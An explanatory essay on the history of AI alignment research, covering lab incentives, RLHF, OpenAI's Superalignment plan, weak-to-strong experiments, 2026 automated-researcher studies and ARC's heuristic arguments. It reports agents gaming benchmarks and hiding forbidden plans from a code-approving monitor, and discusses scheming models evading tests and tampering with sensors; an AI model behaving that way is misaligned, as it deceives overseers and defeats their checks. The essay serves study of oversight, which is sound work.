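Wentworth calls the drift "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park. In a critical review posted under *The Field of AI Alignment*, a commenter replies that much of this is correct prioritisation. If one problem matters ten times as much as another but an hour of work on it achieves a hundredth as much, the hour is better spent on the less important problem. The commenter also says that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of some newcomers. Wentworth's model is meant to explain why most alignment researchers are streetlighting, but he assumes that they are and doesn't try to show it.

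Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends simple methods on scientific grounds in the comments on *What just happened?*. He argues that if researchers tried debate without first studying RLHF, and debate seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether the arguments between the AIs had helped or whether ordinary human feedback alone had produced the result. He also values practical applications because they help separate real insights from illusory ones. Ngo thinks that asking only whether a method works yields very little information. He would rather researchers investigated whatever is surprising about it, as Darwin did with birds and beetles.

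Marks's argument is a good reason to study RLHF first, but not to stop there, because solving the tractable problems may not be enough to solve alignment. Wentworth describes a researcher, Carol, who notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see how to begin on that problem, so she returns to an easier one and justifies the choice afterwards. One justification he gives as an example is that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problems. That might be a rationalisation in Carol's case, but it is also a serious proposal that others reached by argument.

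### Which view of safety a company adopts

Wentworth also describes the head of an AI company, "Sam", who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers. "Eliezer" tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. "Paul" has a different model, which someone reading it loosely could take to sometimes permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's model, and the version that spreads through the company favours racing even more than Paul's own. Wentworth leaves open whether Sam is cynical or sincerely concerned but bad at noticing his own rationalisations.

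The names in the parable are an obvious hint, but Ngo also offers some actual evidence about OpenAI. He says Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, although Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI, while his reputation for careful thought about alignment made the company's direction look sounder. This fits the part of the parable in which the company's version of a theory differs from the theorist's.

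Ngo also recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress towards AGI would be safer, because it would use up spare computing power before that power could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would create more computing power, he concluded that Altman had lied about his motives. Altman could have changed his mind or had several aims, but the factory plan undercuts the safety argument he had given.

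Companies can also control which views outsiders hear. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, replied to Ngo that researchers who were asked about existential risk had guidance to call such talk alarmism from science fiction, promise that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Making it easier to acknowledge the risk in public took months of internal advocacy, and the resistance came from the middle layers of the organisation, not the top. What DeepMind researchers said in public in those years is therefore poor evidence of the standard they held in private.

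Wentworth's idea is also hard to test because a company whose leaders decided that nobody should build AGI would stop being a leading AI company. The leaders of the companies that remain will hold views that permit building it, whether or not those views are correct, so outsiders can learn very little from the fact that they hold them.

### GPT-3, WebGPT and ChatGPT as safety work

Ngo's own explanation in *What just happened?* is about how researchers reason. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to refer to a group of people who justified their work by its expected effects on how AGI would go, and who almost never called out misuse of such arguments. Those effects were hard to predict, so people could easily find a scenario in which whatever they already wanted to do would help.

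Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to "have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", according to her book *Empire of AI*. Irving recalled that the researchers decided to make their models stronger after struggling to get them to obey instructions. Amodei then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Ngo believes Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China as well as advance safety research.

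By 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project because models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. One person on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing product ever and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

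Looking things up can make a system's answers more accurate, but has little to do with whether it would deceive people when it had something to gain. A researcher then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied to Ngo that they had argued at the time with everyone involved that the reasoning was obviously wrong. This supports Ngo's claim that the justification was weak, and shows that being paid by OpenAI did not force people to accept it.

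DeepMind had paid little attention to the early GPT models, because its leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learn in simulated worlds. According to Mallaby, Irving's arrival from OpenAI was the deciding factor in changing this. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo considers this argument insincere, because the same people went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That inference seems too strong, since adjusting a model that has already learned from human writing is quite different from training an agent on rewards alone.

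Anthropic's first paper described an attempt to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic argued that capable general-purpose models had made it possible to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant, the predecessor of Claude, so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. Both descriptions are accurate. Researchers need an assistant before they can study how to supervise it, and building one also gives a company most of a product.

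Ngo's best evidence about motives is about himself. He writes that OpenAI's prestige was a large part of why he joined. He also found that he had once voted strongly against a post critical of the field's relationship with OpenAI, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating the company. He infers most other people's motives from how convenient their arguments were, a method that can be used against anyone. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one commenter suspected that people believe ordinary deep learning will solve alignment because the belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. Another replied that he had heard the same kind of argument about theorists, who supposedly choose alignment because a job at a non-profit is more fun than competing in mainstream machine learning.

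Ngo also revised parts of his account after publishing it. He had said that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even an influential paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. He withdrew this after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publication. He was also surprised to learn that Yudkowsky had welcomed OpenAI's later work on training models to summarise text using human feedback. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had predicted that their method would break down if pushed too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

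### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano has since defended his work on RLHF. One of his arguments that Ngo quotes is that RLHF did not matter much to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. Ngo answers that contractors preferred even a small InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT partly on feedback from the same contractors, and Ngo concedes that allowing for this might shrink the difference a lot. A remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, supports Ngo better. Hassabis had expected human feedback to be too simple to work on Sparrow, but concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

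Christiano's other main argument is that if developers spend several years avoiding an easy way to improve AI, they create an overhang. Computers keep getting better in the meantime, so AI may improve very suddenly when somebody finally tries it. Christiano wrote that neglecting language-model agents would create "dry tinder", and that investing in them sooner would make later progress significantly slower. He thought avoiding RLHF would likewise lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then react in a rush. For the same reason, he preferred that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

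Ngo thinks the simplest model of progress is that doing things earlier lets people do more later. Each person who wanted to speed up one part of AI development assumed that another limit, such as the supply of chips, would still hold AI back. But the success of language models also attracted money for chips. AI investment accounted for 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If safety researchers find reasons to remove every limit in turn, none will be left to slow AI down later.

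One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. Its defenders accept that early work brings powerful AI sooner, but they claim that AI then passes through the most dangerous levels of ability more slowly, because fewer chips exist by then. This would give society more time when experiments and warnings are most useful. Another commenter answered that AI now seems likely to start improving itself just as spending on chips is growing fastest, which would make that early work badly timed.

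Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had delayed its chatbot, so neither side can prove its case. If Christiano is right, the argument justifies building sooner, but it doesn't show how much evidence of safety developers need once AI reaches those dangerous levels.

### What a safety-minded company might add

The usual argument for joining a leading AI company is that others will build AI anyway, so it is better if some of the builders fear the consequences. One of Ngo's critics points out that Google, Facebook and Nvidia all had AI researchers who would have continued without the alignment community. When senators first heard warnings about extinction, those giving the warnings could cite the heads of AI companies. If everyone worried about AI had stayed out of these companies, those giving the warnings would have looked like outsiders and faced companies united against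 them.

Ngo replies that many of the people meant by "someone else" belonged to the same community. Researchers concerned about alignment were deeply involved in the chatbots that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all developing by 2022, and each group could cite the others as a reason to continue. It is uncertain how much this sped up AI development, but one commenter estimated two to four years at most.

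Anthropic gave up an advantage at least once. Amodei has said that the company had a usable Claude chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it, for fear of accelerating a race. Ngo credits Anthropic for this, although one commenter wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. The decision also shows why restraint is hard to sustain. The same commenter thought that if Anthropic had released first, Claude might have become the chatbot ordinary people use, and Anthropic would now have more political influence.

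Marks thinks safety work has improved the models themselves. He says today's AIs could do a lot more damage than they do. They usually write out reasoning that people can monitor, and they can help with vague tasks such as investigating an incident, which matters if they are to assist with safety. He attributes part of this to building AI from language models. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected, but thinks that was mostly luck.

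Raemon, another commenter, questions whether companies needed idealists for this. A company already wants to fix visible problems, such as a model that cheats or insults customers, because they make the product worse. Safety researchers who fix them early may only make the next model arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve problems that are harder to see and have no commercial value. A reply to Raemon points out that a problem can be visible enough for a company to want to fix it without being alarming enough for the world to stop and wait. Both points seem right, and they suggest that company safety teams add most by working on problems customers would never notice.

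### How far employment predicts the standard

Christiano argued for prosaic alignment before he joined OpenAI, but the large effort on RLHF came after he joined. People at OpenAI also made the argument for WebGPT, which the company wanted to build. So employment explains what people worked on better than it explains Christiano's view of what would be enough to solve alignment.

Some later choices don't fit the idea that researchers simply followed money and prestige. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small theory group. Ngo answers that people have less to gain by staying after a few years at a leading company. The researchers' response to bad news reflects less well on them. According to Ngo, the original version of Christiano's retrospective on RLHF did not mention ChatGPT, the most obvious way in which the work might have done harm.

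People inside the companies disagree, with Leike more optimistic than Pachocki. Marks states a standard that applies to each generation of AI in turn. A model must not successfully take over, and it must help enough in making its successor safe that the successor will meet the same two conditions. Ngo objects that people have no reliable way to tell how close a model is to taking over, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. He would rather require an AI to gain less power for itself than people gain by using it, but admits it is hard to say what should count.

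Researchers who left the companies are not all stricter than those who stayed. Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. Irving, who moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, still thinks that safety work in the labs often does more good than harm, but he found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day". Among people outside the companies, Wentworth thinks most of the field is avoiding the real problem, while Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic than several of the company researchers.

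MIRI's view that nobody should be building such systems yet seems to be the rarest inside the companies. People who hold it seldom apply to work there, so comparing employees with outsiders can't show whether the companies change people's minds or merely attract those who already agree.

Employment also affects what outsiders can learn. Marks says he would be glad for every developer to know about his work, which he takes as one sign that it isn't mainly meant to help Anthropic win. But he admits that he now publishes less than he used to. Some of his results involve details of how Anthropic trains its models, and others would make models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues who want to stay ahead. To his credit, he also warns under his own name that an AI company's staff may select favourable evidence and exaggerate how much good a recruit would do there. Ngo's readers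 had more reason to believe this from him than from a rival. He recommends that people considering such a job talk to thoughtful people who don't work at an AI company.

Academic researchers disagree even about what alignment means. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and only 609 as a mixture. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. The division is not clean, however, because roughly half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study left out preprints, so it probably missed a lot of company research.

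According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves. This difference is separate from the argument over how high the standard should be, because an AI could meet Marks's two conditions in every generation and still do exactly what an unjust employer wanted.

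## The automated alignment researcher and the effect of short timelines

Wentworth's Carol justified working on an easier problem by saying that near-term AIs would solve the harder ones. In 2023 OpenAI made a version of that idea its official plan. Under this plan, people would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, and leave the job of aligning superintelligence to it.

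Supporters of this plan tend to argue both that it would be enough, because people can tell good alignment research from bad, and that powerful AI is coming too soon for anything slower. The second argument depends on forecasts, which have changed a lot since 2020.

### Forecasts since 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough computing to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her median date was about 2050. AI Impacts asks published machine-learning researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey it published in September 2026, that date was 2042. The expected wait fell from about 24 years to 16, with three years of the drop due to time passing and five to the earlier forecast.

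In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Medians on the site had moved later since 2025, so not all timelines have kept getting shorter.

METR measures the length of task that a leading model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. To predict from this trend when AI will do human-level research, someone has to decide how long a task it must be able to complete. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

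### What a deadline can justify

A constructed example shows what shorter forecasts do to a slow research programme. Suppose that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and that the median wait is m years. The chance that a 20-year programme finishes first is then:

P(finishes first) = 2^(−20/m)

This is 63% if m is 30, 25% if m is 10, and 6% if m is 5. Real forecasts don't have exactly this shape, but under any forecast that puts most of the probability in the next few years, a programme that needs 20 years is unlikely to finish in time.

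A hypothetical comparison can also include a quicker, four-year programme. In this example, the slow programme has an 80% chance of working if it finishes, and the quick one has a 15% chance.

| Median wait for AI | Slow programme finishes first | Finishes first and works | Quick programme finishes first | Finishes first and works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 63% | 50% | 91% | 14% |
| 10 years | 25% | 20% | 76% | 11% |
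| 5 years | 6% | 5% | 57% | 9% |

With a median of five years, researchers who have to pick one programme should pick the quick one, even if that means changing what they work on. Its chance of working once it is finished is still 15% in every row, because the date on which AI arrives doesn't affect whether a method is adequate. Researchers who switch should still expect to fail about nine times in ten.

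The table also shows why someone might draw the opposite conclusion, as MIRI did. If governments could slow AI down enough to move the median from five years to ten, the slow programme would have a 20% chance, which is higher than either programme's chance with a five-year median.

### Leike's minimal product

Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, set out the idea of aiming for an automated researcher in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The idea did not begin as a response to a deadline. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" from start-ups, where it means the simplest version of something that is already useful. His minimal viable product for alignment was an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs.

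His main reason was that people may be unable to solve alignment once and for all, since humanity can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems. An AI that helps with research would extend what people can solve. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also thought judging an alignment idea is often easier than having one, so a person could pick the best of a hundred machine-written proposals, or use other AI systems to help pick the best of a million.

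Such an AI would need less alignment than a general assistant. It could do useful research without access to the open internet, and people could benefit from it even if it didn't tell them everything it knew. Leike also hoped it would end the shortage of researchers to work on promising alignment projects. An organisation with an automated researcher could make more progress by buying more computing power.

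Leike himself acknowledged the main drawback, which is that an AI that can do empirical alignment research can probably do ordinary AI research too, and may speed that up more. He replied that ordinary AI research would be automated at about the same time anyway. This reply is convenient for a company that was going to build such models in any case, but it may still be correct. It does not address Soares's point that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. If one part has to take five years, a thousand fast researchers may finish everything else and still have to wait.

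One commenter considered Leike's idea extremely important and thought that getting good research out of early AIs mattered about as much as doing alignment research directly. The two were also hard to separate, because the best way to prepare to automate a kind of work may be to do a lot of it first.

Leike's argument is relevant because it is about what people and machines can do. Whether it is right depends mostly on his claim about judging ideas.

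### Superalignment

OpenAI added the deadline in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said that superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and that existing methods, including RLHF, would not be enough to control it. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would try to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

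The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. To align the first one, the team would need a training method that worked on tasks people find hard to judge, partly by having AIs help evaluate other AIs. It would then validate the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Next, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst cases. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, describes the last step as using the trustworthy researcher to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

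The system that people themselves had to align had become narrower, but OpenAI still asked for at least as much confidence as before. In a footnote, it wrote that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety communities. This made outsiders the judges, whereas OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 gave that role to executives. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped the team's findings would let everyone plan accordingly.

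Mowshowitz praised the announcement for admitting that existing methods would not scale, but he objected to the goal. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, he argued that a human-level alignment researcher is already an AGI. If so, the plan assumes that people can align an AGI without the help the AGI was supposed to provide. Leike answered in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how to align a vastly smarter system, but that aligning the next generation of a model is a substantially easier problem. This approach works only if each generation is close enough to the last for people, with the last one's help, to judge whether they have aligned it.

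### Weak models teaching strong ones

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human with a small language model. It worked like this:

1. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples. It made mistakes.
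2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The larger model might simply have copied the small one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that it already knew how to do the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels would be enough to indicate what they wanted. They measured this with the "performance gap recovered":

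PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% right with perfect supervision, a large model that gets 75% right after learning from the small model has recovered half of the gap.

They tried this on 22 standard language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker system from 2019. When the training also rewarded confident predictions, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80%. But no method worked consistently in all three settings, and the results were particularly poor for predicting people's preferences, the task that RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without further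 research. In a follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, a version of the confidence reward was the only technique tested that showed possible signs of helping consistently.

The experiment let researchers empirically study a problem that had mostly been theoretical, but Burns and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses. First, GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks well. Nobody has written text that demonstrates superhuman skill, so that skill may be harder to draw out of a model. Second, a superhuman model will probably understand very well how people think, which could make it more likely to predict what a human supervisor would say, errors included. GPT-4 had much less reason to have learned what errors a small model makes.

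The score also measures average accuracy. A model that recovers 80% of the gap still makes some of its supervisor's mistakes, and the score doesn't show whether any of them matter for safety. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proof that the problem was tractable, and did not recommend using them on real products.

### The team's end

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a planned four-year effort. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

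Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* spoke to half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). They all said that the team never got anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. Most thought the problem became worse after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

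In Kahn's account, the plan ended for institutional reasons. The team lost its resources and then its leaders, and nothing suggests that an experiment had discredited the plan. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach to safety that relied on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn understood this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the ones OpenAI was developing. OpenAI stopped funding the team whose job was to find out what would be enough to make superintelligence safe, but it never announced that testing would be enough.

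### The community's plan in 2024

The idea outlived the team. A LessWrong writer looking back in 2026 recalls a three-part plan for "victory" in mid-2024:

- buy time, mainly through voluntary company commitments and government red lines
- build AIs capable enough to do useful research, but not too dangerous, and get them to do it
- turn that research into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence

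The alignment methods for the second part could be makeshift, because they only had to work on models good enough to make researchers two or three times as productive, not on a superintelligence. The writer says that the third part got the least attention and that many people hoped to "wing it" all the way to superintelligence.

One assumption behind this plan was that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. The lack of ability supports the claim that people need an automated researcher, but the lack of time is only a reason to start on one soon.

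A commenter replied that this had been the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. The writer also thinks the plan went badly in one important respect, because many of the governance plans failed and AI progressed faster than expected. But makeshift alignment went a fair bit better than the writer expected in 2024. So the community had made progress on the second part of its plan without gaining the extra time the first part was meant to provide.

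### Automated researchers in 2026

By 2026 companies could test whether AI could do some of this research. In April, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study of whether models that were helping to build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. Anthropic gave AI agents the problem from the 2023 experiment, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they outperformed human researchers.

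A larger study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the existing research, invented training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and posted the scores for the other agents to build on.

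Each problem had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

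The agents improved scores on all ten problems. Their top methods also helped on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing continued to work on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they also reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI plays out difficult scenarios with the model over several turns.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

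Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per problem and count only the best. Perhaps more surprisingly, the agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This gives some support to Leike's hope that computing can substitute for scarce researchers, at least on problems where attempts can be scored.

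Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to the plan itself, in which a model helps align a stronger successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, but they were written to raise that same audit score, and the early version had already been through some alignment training.

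A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that approved its code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report involved detected cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model confirmed in its own work.

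The version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It says that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works, while the paper says only that evaluations chosen in advance do. The paper's wording is better because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and AI models graded some of the answers. The study shows that agents can reduce failures that people have already identified and learned to measure, but not that they can find unknown ones. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

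OpenAI made a broader claim in September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that by its own measurements it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

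An intern falls short of the researcher that Superalignment was meant to build. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The measurements also cover AI research in general. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but it doesn't report how well its agents do at alignment. It also says that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement while staying aligned. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that at the same time, Pachocki published a call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki, who is responsible for building the automated researcher, evidently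 saw the deadline as a reason to ask for more time as well as to work faster.

### Checking the researcher's work

Superalignment was supposed to handle systems whose work people cannot judge. An automated researcher may produce that kind of work, so checking it may be the original problem again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this objection in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Irving, who devised debate.

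Bowkis and colleagues assume that the automated researchers are not scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. Even then, someone eventually has to combine the research into one estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. They argue that this estimate depends on tasks with no clear test of success, where people's judgement is systematically wrong. For example, a safe experiment can't give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so someone must judge how well its behaviour in a mock-up predicts what it would do if the chance were real.

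Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose ten experiments each have a 70% chance of exposing a scheming model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides the scheming from every experiment. The chance of missing it is then at least 10%. Even if all ten experiments were reported correctly, a reader who treated them as independent would be badly overconfident.

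Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training rewards the AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that this is a test. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. Eventually their arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

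Leike replies to such objections that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In 2022 he added that if people can't judge an alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they can't safely adopt proposals from other people either. This is a good answer to anyone who wants human theorists to solve the problem instead, but not to someone who would rather not build superintelligence until people can judge the proposals. Leike also argues that people can read the work of a researcher at their own level. That addresses the last of the reasons above but not the others, since scientists have often read each other's work and agreed on something false.

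Experiments eventually corrected the physicists who believed in the ether. Bowkis and colleagues think most sciences progress this way despite poor judgement, but that alignment can't rely on such correction because it might come only after someone has released a dangerous model. How serious this is depends on whether early failures will be small enough to survive.

A different response is to give AI only the work that people can check. Chen and colleagues did this, citing the objection as a reason for choosing problems with benchmarks. This makes the research safer but leaves out the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. People would still have to make those judgements themselves, based on far more evidence than they could read.

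Two ways remain to train an AI to make such judgements well. Developers could train it on similar tasks that have known answers and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to check whether it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate and related methods do. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing versions of these methods are ready for this, because experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions and the methods have no good way to combine the answers when the evidence overlaps.

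They do not claim that the problem is insoluble. One test they suggest is to give non-experts a question that experts can answer, let an AI help them, and see which oversight methods lead them to the right answer. Companies could run such tests now, and good results would support Leike's claim. But the tests would be limited in the same way as the weak-to-strong experiment, because somebody already knows the answer.

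## Theory groups after MIRI: ARC, Safeguarded AI and Sequent

Several groups kept looking for a theory after MIRI gave up its own programme. Unlike MIRI, they mostly tried to say something rigorous about the neural networks that companies were already training. The dates suggest that these groups had not collapsed before the field settled for testing, so a lack of people trying to offer something better probably wasn't the reason.

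| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Paul Christiano founds the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| 2023 | Timaeus begins applying a mathematical theory of learning to alignment |
| Early 2024 | The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) publishes its plan for Safeguarded AI |
| April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| November 2025 | ARIA announces that it has dropped a large part of the Safeguarded AI plan |
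| January 2026 | David Dalrymple, who runs Safeguarded AI, cuts his estimate of the risk of extinction |
| June 2026 | Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus found Sequent, later renamed Resolution |
| By late August 2026 | Resolution announces a $160 million grant |

In 2016, Christiano argued for working on known methods, and by early 2022 OpenAI was training its language models on human feedback. Companies were therefore relying on behavioural evidence before most of these events. The record also lists more groups opening than closing.

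Only the Future of Humanity Institute closed outright. Nick Bostrom had founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it worked more on philosophy and extinction risks than on mathematics. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This dispute with the university is hardly evidence about whether theory can work.

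### ARC's heuristic arguments

ARC has looked for something between a proof and a test, which it calls a heuristic argument. Such an argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But the chance that a number near n is prime is about 1/ln n, so if n and n + 2 were unrelated, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for every number up to a billion predicts about 2.6 million pairs. But n and n + 2 are related. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes n + 2 more likely to be prime. Divisibility by three and by larger primes has a smaller effect in the other direction. Correcting for all this raises the estimate to 3,425,308, compared with a true count of 3,424,506.

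Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic estimate never settles a question, because someone can always notice another connection and revise it. But heuristic arguments can provide useful information about quantities that nobody can prove anything about.

ARC would like to do the same for neural networks. Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance of doing something catastrophic on an ordinary input. A developer would need about three billion clean tests to be reasonably sure that the chance was no higher. A heuristic argument could estimate the chance of a failure from the network's learned numbers and how they combine, even if the failure never appeared in testing. It would certify a probability for a stated range of inputs, but would not guarantee that the failure could never happen. ARC also hopes to recognise when a model has produced a reassuring answer for an unusual reason, such as tampering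 with the evidence.

To make this work, ARC needs a mechanical procedure that takes a quantity Y and an argument π and returns an estimate, written G(Y | π). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), by Christiano and others, proposes that such a procedure should be unable to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

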